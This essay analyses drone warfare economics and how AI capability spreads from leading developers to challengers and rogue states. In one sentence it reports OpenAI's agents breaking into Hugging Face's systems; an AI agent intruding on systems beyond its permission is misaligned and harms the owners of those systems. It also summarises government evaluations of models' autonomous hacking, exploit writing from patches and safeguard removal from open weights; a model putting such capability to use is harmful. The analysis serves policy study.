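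Interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air, cost far less. Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) gives a price of $3,000 to $5,000 for Ukrainian models and cites President Volodymyr Zelensky's claim that they succeed over 60% of the time. In February 2026, however, they flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed just over 1,500 drones, a success rate of about 24%. The cost of each success may be lower than that rate suggests, since an interceptor that finds no target can sometimes return.

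| Defence against one $35,000 Shahed | Defender spends | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Two Patriots at $4 million | $8 million | 229 |
| Two air-to-air missiles at $1 million | $2 million | 57 |
| Interceptor drones at $5,000, 24% success | $21,000 | 0.6 |
| Interceptor drones at $5,000, 60% success | $8,300 | 0.24 |

The price of the Shahed is the least certain of these figures. Early in the war, Russia negotiated prices of $193,000 to $290,000 each for Iranian-made Shaheds, according to hacked documents described by the Kyiv Independent. At $193,000, the cost ratio of two Patriots to one Shahed falls to about 41. Production in Russia may since have cut the cost to as little as $20,000. That supports Tegmark's point about scale, since the drone seems to have become much cheaper once a large state built factories for it.

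The ratio also ignores what the drone would have destroyed. Iran destroyed a radar belonging to THAAD, an American system that stops ballistic missiles at high altitude. CBS News' *Iran War could cost $2 billion per month, Congressional Budget Office estimates* puts the price of such a radar at roughly $500 million. Firing two Patriots at a drone is worthwhile if the drone has more than a 1.6% chance of destroying such a radar. A defence with a high ratio may not last, even though any single shot can still be worthwhile.

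### When stocks run out before money

A rich country can afford for a long time to shoot down drones with missiles that cost far more. According to SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm, the United States spent $954 billion on its military in 2025. Iran came 38th on SIPRI's list, and $8 billion a year is a reasonable round figure for its spending. On that estimate, the American budget is about 119 times as large. A Patriot costs 114 times as much as a Shahed, so firing one Patriot at one Shahed takes about the same share of each country's budget. Firing two takes nearly twice as large a share of the American budget as the Shahed takes of Iran's.

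Ukraine can spend less than Russia and still bear a heavier burden, because Russia's economy is nearly ten times as large. At a ratio of 0.24, Ukraine spends 24 cents for every dollar Russia spends, which is about 2.4 times as large a share of its economy. Cheap defences therefore do not cancel the advantage of a larger economy, although foreign aid pays for part of Ukraine's spending.

The United States runs out of missiles long before it runs out of money. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* cites a CSIS estimate that the US had about 2,200 modern Patriot missiles before the Iran war. At two per target, they could stop at most 1,100 drones, at a cost of $8.8 billion, or less than 1% of a year's military budget. But Iran launched more than 2,000 drones in the first four days of the war, and at that rate the stock would have lasted little more than two days.

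Tom Karako, who directs missile defence research at CSIS, made the same point in a Fox News Digital interview carried by WHMI: "Capacity is even more important than cheap." Lockheed Martin makes about 600 of the newest Patriot missiles a year, or 50 a month, and about half go to allies. Russia makes about 5,800 Shahed-type drones a month, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*. At $35,000 each, a year's output would cost Russia $2.4 billion, or 1.3% of its military spending. Lockheed plans to make 2,000 Patriots a year by 2030, which would be one for every 35 drones Russia makes at its current rate.

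CBO estimates that the Iran war used up $13.1 billion worth of interceptors by 1 August 2026, about 1.4% of a year's American military spending. But it also estimates that the United States has used between half and two thirds of its combined stock of four interceptor types since June 2025, partly to defend Israel. CBO expects rebuilding to take at least five years, while CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates three or more years for Patriot and THAAD. Either delay is long enough to matter in a war with China, which has many ballistic and cruise missiles. A weak state can thus reduce the leader's military advantage over a challenger, even if the weak state has no chance of catching up with the leader.

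### Iran's drones and America's missiles

A few weeks into the Iran war, OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026) described costly American interceptors shooting down cheap Iranian drones over the Gulf. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said the price difference had let Iran drive up the war's cost for the United States.

Drones account for less of the large American bill than this suggests. According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, a study of American missile stocks at the April ceasefire, US forces seldom fired Patriots or the navy's SM-6 missiles at drones. Instead they used guns on helicopters and other aircraft, and air-to-air missiles, some of which cost $1 million each. They needed their best interceptors for ballistic missiles, which no cheap weapon can stop. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days.

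The ratio of 229 fits some of America's Gulf partners better. El Cronista's *A $4 million missile to stop a $35,000 drone* reports that they fired hundreds of Patriots at Shaheds. Fox News cites estimates that Bahrain used as much as 87% of its Patriots, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait about 75%, and Qatar about 40%, though some of those Patriots stopped ballistic missiles rather than drones.

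The United States also spent heavily on its own attacks. By 1 August, according to CBO, it had used $7.3 billion worth of land-attack cruise missiles and spent $10.4 billion on extra flying hours. But cheap drones didn't protect Iran from a superior air force. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the 39 days before the April ceasefire, and after the first week Iran was launching 83% fewer drones and 90% fewer ballistic missiles than at the start.

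Cheap drones may still have helped Iran to keep fighting. The ceasefire collapsed in July, after Iranian attacks on tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, and there was still no deal in November. By then the Pentagon estimated that the war had cost $47.1 billion, about 5% of a year's military spending. Truthout's *Iran Has Shot Down Over $1 Billion Worth of US Drones* relays a New York Times report that Iran had shot down 69 large American drones and, in the second half of November, had struck at least 15 merchant ships leaving the strait under American protection. A Pentagon spokesman called most of the information inaccurate. The large drones cost at least $10 million to $20 million each.

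The Red Sea attacks are an earlier case of the same problem. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, began attacking merchant ships with drones and missiles in November 2023. By January 2025 the US Navy had fired about 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 missiles in defence, according to Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded its surface ships. The missiles cost roughly $2 million and $4 million each, or about $560 million over 14 months, which the United States could easily afford. The Houthis didn't sink an American warship, but traffic through the Suez Canal still fell by more than half because shipowners chose the long route around Africa. An American bombing campaign in the spring of 2025 ended in a truce, but the Houthis sank two more merchant ships that July.

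The US Navy could stop most attacks and still fail to keep a sea route in normal use, because shipowners and insurers may stay away after only a few hits. The cost-exchange ratio compares only the cost of each side's weapons, so it misses much of what the weaker side gained.

### Ukraine's drone industry

Ukraine has used drones on a much larger scale than Iran or the Houthis. Ferguson puts its production at 10,000 to 20,000 a day, or about 4 to 7 million a year, and cites Zelensky's forecast of ten million for 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry said in October that it had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) describes this as a rise in production, although the figure measures deliveries. The increase is consistent with rapid growth, but it doesn't confirm Zelensky's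 forecast.

Ferguson's battlefield figures mostly come from the Ukrainian side. He writes of more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025, and hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026) quotes Zelensky's claim of 819,737 Russian targets hit, which he made at the launch of a scheme to rate the effectiveness of drone units. Zelensky also said that 35,000 Russian soldiers had been killed or badly wounded in December 2025. Ferguson compares a monthly loss of 35,000 with about 29,000 recruits and concludes that Russia's army is shrinking, but some of the wounded may return to duty. His claim that Russian casualties vastly outnumber Ukraine's comes from a private conversation with an investor in Ukraine's defence industry.

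Ferguson's claim that drones cause most casualties has better support. A Latvian intelligence agency attributed 70–80% of the war's deaths and injuries to drones, the same share he gives for Russian casualties. But the agency thought that drones made a strategic breakthrough by either side less likely, and that Western military and political support would decide the outcome. Ferguson attributes Ukraine's success to its ingenuity and to Russia's incompetence and inferior AI, while the agency gives more weight to help from richer countries.

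### What AI contributed

Most of this required little AI. An Iranian Shahed flies to a destination its crew programs before launch, so it is more like a slow, cheap cruise missile than the kind of autonomous weapon the 2015 open letter called for banning.

Many of Ukraine's short-range drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. Jamming often breaks the connection just before impact, so some drones carry software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the last stretch alone. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, an attacker would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7, so the software would be worth buying even if it quadrupled the price of each drone.

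That would be a large gain, but a person still chooses the target. Ferguson describes AI software that helps to find targets almost in real time from satellite images, drone video, hacked security cameras and mobile phones. Such systems depend on communications as well as algorithms. Expansión's *Ucrania convierte los drones en una industria que redefine su guerra* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the American satellite service Starlink cut off Russian forces that had obtained access indirectly, complicating their operations.

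Ferguson expects AI to take over much more. He argues that no human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day or react in time to 10,000 drones arriving together. Cheaper chips would also let every drone carry its own AI and rely less on links that an enemy can jam. These reasons to expect more autonomy are plausible, but they mostly concern wars that have not yet happened. The evidence so far that drones help weak states comes mainly from cheap drones guided by satellite navigation or human pilots, and it may not apply to a force that AI runs.

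### Attack and defence

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and four co-authors studied the wars in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh. They found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and needed support from other forces to be effective. This contradicted the view, held by many writers before the full-scale war in Ukraine, that drones favoured the attacker. None of the three wars they studied involved millions of cheap drones, so Ukraine is a harder test of their argument.

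In Ukraine, drones have mostly helped the defender. Ferguson describes a zone about 20 miles wide along the front where people often survive only minutes. An attacking army has to cross it in the open, while defenders can stay under cover. Ukraine also uses drones to destroy the reconnaissance drones that direct Russian fire. Fakti.bg's *Atlantic Council* (2026) summarises the analyst Mykola Beleskov, who thinks this has helped to slow the Russian offensive but doesn't claim that it decides the war.

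In long-range attacks on cities and power stations, by contrast, the attacker can lose most of its drones and still do damage cheaply. Between late 2022 and the end of 2024, about 90% of Russia's Shahed drones failed to reach their targets. Each drone cost $35,000, so Russia paid about $350,000 per target struck, compared with about $1 million for its most cost-effective missile. The missile carries about twenty times the payload, so drones are the cheaper option only where a small explosion is enough.

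Some later attacks were more successful. On its best day in December 2025, Russia hit targets with 45% of the drones it launched, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. At the same price per drone, each target struck would cost only $78,000. Russia also sends foam and plywood decoys, which made up about a third of its mass attacks by early 2026. Defenders waste interceptors on these decoys, which worsens their real cost-exchange ratio even if every interceptor hits something.

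Ukraine's interceptor drones then improved the defence. In February 2026 they accounted for over 70% of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv, and in May they destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types across the country. Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* reports that Ukraine began to shoot down fewer drones because its leaders had not expected the change. In its first competition for interceptors, in 2024, Ukraine had asked for models that could catch targets flying at up to 150 km/h.

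The advantage in these long-range attacks has shifted between the two sides within months, so a single ratio soon goes out of date. The jet-powered drones also fit poorly with Ferguson's account of Russia as trapped by incompetent old institutions. Russia adapted faster than Ukraine in this case, and about half of the 5,800 Shahed-type drones it makes each month now have jet engines.

### Ferguson's case for the rich

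Ferguson compares early drone warfare to the early internet, before a few giant firms replaced many small ones. In his view, military power apart from nuclear weapons will depend on drone factories, AI and its infrastructure, training data, and a government's ability to use them despite resistance from its own military and industry. He expects China to benefit most because it dominates drone manufacturing and has fewer old systems to protect, although it has fought no war since 1979 and lacks battlefield data. He considers Russia and Western Europe the clear losers and America's position undecided. Ferguson invests in AI companies and funds, which gives him a financial interest in governments spending more on AI, so his figures need the same care as those from Ukraine's drone industry.

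His main evidence is the war with Iran, which he thinks the United States should have won. He argues that with tens of thousands of AI-enabled drones a day, American forces could have destroyed many more Iranian launchers, protected the Gulf's oil facilities and perhaps kept the Strait of Hormuz open.

The United States could have afforded Ferguson's scenario. It has copied the Shahed as LUCAS, a long-range attack drone that also costs $35,000. Launching 10,000 of them a day for 39 days would have cost about $13.7 billion, close to what the country had spent on interceptors by August. But it had far too few LUCAS drones to match even Iran's salvos. Ukraine's output is a poor guide to how quickly the United States could have made enough, because Ukraine relies heavily on FPV drones, which fly only about 20 miles and would have been little use across the Gulf. LUCAS also carries less than half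 the explosive of a Shahed, so copying Ukraine's drone industry would not be enough for the scenario.

Ferguson published his verdict on 19 June 2026, during the ceasefire. He writes both that the United States lost and that the result was a "stalemate/strategic victory" for Iran. "Stalemate" has proved more accurate. After the ceasefire collapsed, President Trump said on 9 November that Iran was "effectively over" militarily, but the fighting continued and the United States was still blockading Iranian ports. The war supports Ferguson's complaint that America had prepared badly. It can't show that a better-prepared America would have won, because nobody has tried the force he describes.

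### A cheap drone and a cheap force

Both readings can be right about different kinds of drone warfare. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, developed a theory that helps explain when each applies. His adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much armed forces must reorganise to use it. High costs favour rich states, but a need for major reorganisation can favour newcomers, because older forces have careers, habits and equipment built around the previous way of fighting.

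The theory predicts something different for each of the forces in these wars. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Force | Money needed | Reorganisation needed | Likely adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaheds fired at fixed targets | Low | Low | Many weaker states and some armed groups |
| Mass FPV and interceptor drones | Moderate | High | States ready to reorganise, such as Ukraine |
| Patriot and THAAD batteries | High | Moderate | Rich states and their partners |
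| AI-run swarms backed by data centres | High | High | At first, perhaps only the United States and China |

The second row shows why a force built from cheap drones can still be expensive. Ukraine's front-line units received an average of more than 1,500 interceptor drones a day last winter. At $3,000 to $5,000 each, a year's supply at that rate costs $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, not counting pilots, radars and software. Iran would have to spend between a fifth and a third of an $8 billion military budget to buy as many. Launching Shaheds at fixed targets requires much less, so Iran could threaten the Gulf without building a force like Ukraine's.

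Ferguson's argument is strongest for the last row of the table, while those who think drones favour the weak are mainly describing the first. The two sides disagree less than his phrase "flatly wrong" suggests. He claims only that AI favours major powers "all else being equal", and he thinks the ability to reorganise may matter more than factories or data. That ability is very close to Horowitz's second condition, and Ferguson considers it the United States' weakest point.

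The theory is difficult to test because reorganisation is much harder to measure than price. If a rich state does badly, one can always say afterwards that it failed to adapt. America's current drone plans are a fairer test, because the money is available and the results are not yet known.

In December 2025 the Pentagon announced a plan to obtain more than 300,000 small drones by 2027. Ferguson says this is roughly one-twentieth of Ukrainian production, which implies that Ukraine makes about 6 million a year. Elsewhere he cites ten million, which would make the fraction about one thirty-third. Both fractions overstate the relative size of the Pentagon's plan, because they compare about two years of its purchases with one year of Ukrainian production.

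The Pentagon also announced agreements in May 2026 to acquire 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles, which Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026) calls a good start. For defence, the United States has guided rockets and interceptor drones such as Coyote and Roadrunner, but it did not have enough cheap interceptors when the Iran war began. It has since deployed Merops interceptors, which were proven in Ukraine and cost under $20,000 each (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Ukraine offered to help against Iranian drones but cautioned that "none of this works" without its pilots, soldiers and specialised software.

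The Pentagon is spending much more on familiar weapons than on small drones. In July 2026 it awarded Lockheed Martin a seven-year contract for new Patriot missiles worth $58.6 billion. Even at $5,000 each, 300,000 small drones would cost only $1.5 billion. Some of that difference is justified, since a small drone can't stop a ballistic missile. But the Patriot contract mainly requires Lockheed to make more of a missile that soldiers already know how to fire, while the drones will be of limited use until the armed forces train enough crews and learn to update the drones' software within weeks.

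## How AI capability spreads from the leader to everyone else

The fourth premise is that what a major power develops spreads to challengers and then to weaker actors. This is easier to believe for AI models than for most weapons, because a state may only have to download a model to match last winter's best, while a drone force like Ukraine's requires factories and trained crews. But the leader's choice also depends on whether its own progress causes the spread, and there is much less evidence about that than about how fast capabilities spread.

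### The routes

Published research is the oldest way AI capability spreads. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a public paper in 2017. People also take methods with them when they change jobs. Some prominent researchers have returned to China from the United States, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to a study Qian cites.

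A developer can also publish the model itself by releasing its trained parameters, or weights. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, run it on private computers and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, though OpenAI and Google have released some too.

The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and sells access over the internet. It can watch for misuse and ban customers, but a customer who hides his identity gets the capability at once. He can also use the model's answers to train another model, which is called distillation. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese companies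 deny that distillation explains their progress.

Theft would give a rival the leader's whole model instead of an imitation. The best-known leak so far involved a much weaker model, Meta's LLaMA. Meta offered it to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the parameters online for anyone to download.

Chips let a challenger train its own models. Some Chinese companies have bought smuggled chips, and others have rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Washington has tightened its rules on such rentals. Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, has reportedly delayed models as a result.

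A militia can use a downloaded model, or a paid one if it avoids detection, but it can't do much with a research paper or a shipment of chips. AI capability therefore usually spreads from the leader to the weakest actors in two steps. A challenger builds models nearly as good as the leader's, then publishes them. The leader can make it harder for the challenger to catch up, but has little control over whether it publishes.

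### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into one index of capability. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had put the average at three months, so the lag is short but not obviously shrinking.

Open-weight models lag the frontier by a similar amount in hacking ability. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only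 as far as a model released almost seven months before it.

The narrowing may not have lasted. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, although the two organizations use different tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a third estimate of 5.7 months, from Lyptus Research. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking tasks the best models can handle, measured by how long they take a human, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. By those figures, open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

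The gap between the United States and China is harder to determine because people measure it in different ways. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That comparison ends in December 2025. The best recent measure is probably *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, found a lag of about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

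Other analysts think the gap has nearly gone. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as calling it "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap on LiveBench, a public test, fell from 15% earlier in the year to 3% in the autumn, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

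Estimates of a 3% gap and a six-month gap can both be accurate, because a large difference in ability barely changes the score on a test that has become easy for all the leading models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

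Another advantage of private tests is that developers can't train their models on them. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But people who run private tests often use Chinese models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse than the original. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which is one reason to prefer its figure of six months.

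The date of a comparison also matters, because a challenger looks closest to the leader just after it releases a model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world when it came out in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September.

### Falling costs without a leak

If training keeps getting cheaper, as *AI and Cheap Weapons* predicts, dangerous capabilities will spread even if nobody publishes, sells or steals a model, because smaller companies and poorer states can train their own. They may develop these capabilities without seeking a weapon, since a model trained for medical research on viruses could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

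Researchers dispute how fast the computing needed for a given level of AI performance falls. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a nearly threefold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

In Epoch AI's data, a DeepSeek model from May 2025 matches the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier by Anthropic, with about an eighth of the computing. If the computing needed for a given score fell threefold a year, it would fall by only about a quarter in three months. DeepSeek may already have been more efficient, or its model may have learned from the outputs of other companies' models. The computing figures are also estimates.

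Estimates of running costs vary just as much. UK AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is four months older, cost $15.17, about 2.5 times as much. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, while Opus 4.5, which is five months older, cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. These are advertised prices, so they also reflect each company's profit margin.

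Suppose that a capability costs $100 million to train today. It will cost $1 million once the cost has fallen a hundredfold, which takes

years = ln(100) / ln(yearly fall)

| Cost falls each year by a factor of | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Reaches $1 million in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | $56 million | $31 million | $17 million | 7.8 years |
| 3 | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million | 4.2 years |
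| 6 | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.5 million | 2.6 years |

The $100 million covers only the final training run. A newcomer also needs researchers, data and money for failed experiments. If these bring the total to $400 million, and everything gets cheaper at the same rate, the wait grows to 5.5 years if costs fall threefold a year and 3.3 years if they fall sixfold. The newcomer must also know the efficient methods, which companies increasingly keep to themselves, and get chips that it may not be allowed to buy. Some methods may save much more in very large training runs than in small ones, in which case a poor group's costs would fall more slowly than the average.

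The most important factor missing from the cost estimate is copying, which gives others the capability much sooner. Even if training costs fall sixfold a year, the cost of matching the capability takes 31 months to reach $1 million. In UK AISI's tests, open-weight models matched earlier closed ones on cyber tasks after 4 to 7 months, and anyone can download them without paying for training. *AI and Cheap Weapons* doubted that voluntary release was the main danger, but so far it has spread capability much faster than falling costs have. Falling costs would matter more if companies stopped publishing their models. They would also make that restraint temporary, because more and more companies could train a comparable model and publish it.

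### What the leader keeps

New AI capabilities are getting more expensive, even as old ones get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although this includes the cost of serving customers. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million. Epoch AI also estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

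If a frontier training run costs $100 million today and the cost of matching its capability falls by two-thirds every year, matching it would cost $1 million in about four years. If the cost of a new frontier run doubled every year, it would reach about $1.8 billion by then. The leader would still be well ahead, and cheaper training would have helped it too.

Whether that lead protects anyone depends on the danger. In hacking, a defender with a better model can find and repair flaws before attackers get a model that could exploit them. But if a weaker model can help someone make a deadly pathogen, the leader's better model protects people only if the leader has used it to prepare vaccines or other defences. A steady lead of six months might therefore reassure the United States about China while doing little to protect it from a terrorist group.

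The lead doesn't fully protect against hackers either. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Developers had already repaired these flaws, but publishing the repairs showed attackers where the flaws were. Each attack cost about $1,000 to make. Cheap models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

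In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. UK AISI ranked the gains in hacking ability from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, among the largest since its tests began. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute over Mythos pointless.

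Later tests suggest that this was premature. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best models managed to run their own code in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. GLM-5.3 followed in August. On Epoch AI's measure, it matched closed models from six or seven months earlier, which were probably older than Mythos Preview.

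Restricted access can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI sold access to GPT-5.5 from April, with safeguards. The jump may have been harder to copy than earlier ones. A model doesn't have to match the leading models to be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the entire simulated attack in one of ten attempts, though there were no active defenders. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it a way in.

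### If the leader slowed down

Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones while both have improved enormously. This could be because Chinese companies mostly copy American ones, in which case capability would spread more slowly if the leader slowed down. But the gap would also stay steady if Chinese companies had started later and worked independently at the same speed, and then they would keep improving whatever the leader did.

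Events in late 2026 give some support to the first explanation. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and American companies have made it harder to see how their models reason. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with these changes, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. Losing access to the outputs of American models would matter little if Chinese companies didn't depend on them.

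Washington tightened access to chips at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much of any slowdown comes from each cause. The nine-month figure is also a projection, and much of the reporting behind it relies on unconfirmed accounts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests the gap might also widen because American companies now use AI to build AI faster, which would happen even without any copying.

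There is also evidence that challengers can advance without help. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the 3% figure, attributes Chinese progress to growing expertise and to researchers' skill at getting more out of the hardware they have. Qian thinks a shortage of advanced chips is the main constraint on Chinese companies, and an American slowdown would not give them more chips. It would give them no reason to speed up, but they would continue at whatever pace they can manage alone.

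How much a leader delays open models by stopping depends on how fast its followers progress without anyone to copy. Suppose, for illustration, that open models are six months behind the leader, and that the leader would reach some capability in a year if it raced. Open models would then have it in 18 months. If the leader instead stops today, the followers catch up in six months by copying its existing models, and then have a year's worth of progress to make alone. If they are half as fast without anyone to copy, this takes them 24 months, and open models have the capability after 30 months instead of 18. If they are just as fast alone, open models still have it after 18 months, and the leader has given up its advantage without delaying them.

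Nobody has measured how fast the followers would advance without the leader, so the size of the delay is conjecture. But even the more favourable case changes how we should count E, the existing advantage that the leader loses when others copy its weapon. A leader that races is responsible only for the harm that the copies do because they arrived 12 months sooner. Tegmark's point that a superpower's factories flood the black market is more persuasive for drones, since a group that can't build a good drone itself may never get one unless somebody mass-produces it. With AI models, the leader's restraint would probably only delay when others get them.

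A year's delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to repair software or prepare for pandemics. A leader might get some of that delay, and keep its lead, by letting fewer people buy access to its most dangerous models, though that wouldn't reduce the risk of losing control of them.

The second step, publication, may not continue either. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to give away models that are slightly worse than their American competitors' models. Those reasons could weaken if they overtook the United States, because they would then have a lead to protect. Alibaba has already kept the parameters of its larger Qwen 4 model private.

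## What rogue states gain and what still deters them

Isolated governments can now download an AI model that is only months behind the frontier, and they can gain from it without overtaking anybody. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, these governments would have to wait longer for good AI. Under the earlier test, a government adopts a weapon if its gain exceeds the price, the expected punishment and any lead it gives up. These terms have very different values for a weak government that fears for its survival.

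### A weak government's incentives

North Korea's rulers gain a lot from a weapon that makes an enemy hesitate, and more than a government that nobody threatens would. They could not win a conventional war against the United States, and they might lose their lives as well as their positions. American officials accept much of this. *Rubio says Kim Jong Un wants nukes for regime survival* (Jooheon Kim, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in November 2026 that Kim Jong Un wants nuclear weapons to keep his regime in power, not to take territory.

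North Korea gains from cheap AI weapons and has no lead in AI to lose, but the frontier race could still threaten its best protection, its nuclear arsenal. WTOP News' *Kim Jong Un utiliza la guerra con Irán para justificar la decisión* (2026) puts that arsenal at dozens of warheads. If AI makes it possible to find mobile launchers in satellite data, an arsenal that small will be in danger long before Russia's is. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. The test leaves this loss out because it happens whatever North Korea does, but the danger gives Kim a reason to build more warheads.

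Sanctions deter a state least when it is already under them. The United Nations reimposed its sanctions on Iran in September 2025, which froze Iranian assets abroad and halted arms deals, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Threatening Iran with more sanctions over AI-guided drones would do little more to deter it. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions works mainly on states that depend on the United States, and that most of these states never start a nuclear weapons programme. The governments that defy the threat are the ones with least to lose, so sanctions look less effective than they are.

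The remaining deterrent is force, because a rogue state has cities, bases and leaders that an enemy can find. The United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes on Iran in the first 12 hours of the 2026 war, according to *AI, lasers and satellites* (Sherman, 2026). But the threat of force works only if a government expects to be safer when it complies. As the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a threat to shoot somebody who takes another step includes a promise not to shoot if he stops.

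A promise not to attack a state that holds back can decide whether the threat deters it, as an example with invented numbers shows. The rogue state still gains 10 from the weapon and gives up 4 to build it, and the fall of the regime counts as a loss of 30. Building the weapon brings a 40% chance of an attack that topples the government before the weapon is ready. If holding back is perfectly safe, building adds an expected loss of 12 from attack, for a total of 16, so the government holds back. If it expects a 25% chance of the same attack even when it holds back, building adds only 15 percentage points to the risk, an expected loss of 4.5. The total falls to 8.5 and the government builds, although building still brings a 40% chance of attack. With these numbers, the threat deters the state only if building raises the risk by more than 20 points.

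### North Korea, Libya and Iran

In March 2026, Kim Jong Un told North Korea's parliament that "the present situation clearly proves" his country was right to keep its nuclear weapons, according to Ada Derana's *Kim Jong Un says Iran war justifies North Koreas decision* (2026). He didn't name Iran, but the war there was less than a month old. PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that in November he called for more nuclear weapons, days after ignoring an offer from President Trump to meet.

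North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and has since tested five more, though its long-range missiles have never had a full test. Nobody attacked it in the half-century before the first nuclear test, and nobody has since. The Clinton administration considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon in 1994 but decided against it, partly because North Korean artillery could shell Seoul. North Korea also has a defence treaty with China. The bomb has probably made an attack even less likely, but the record can't show by how much.

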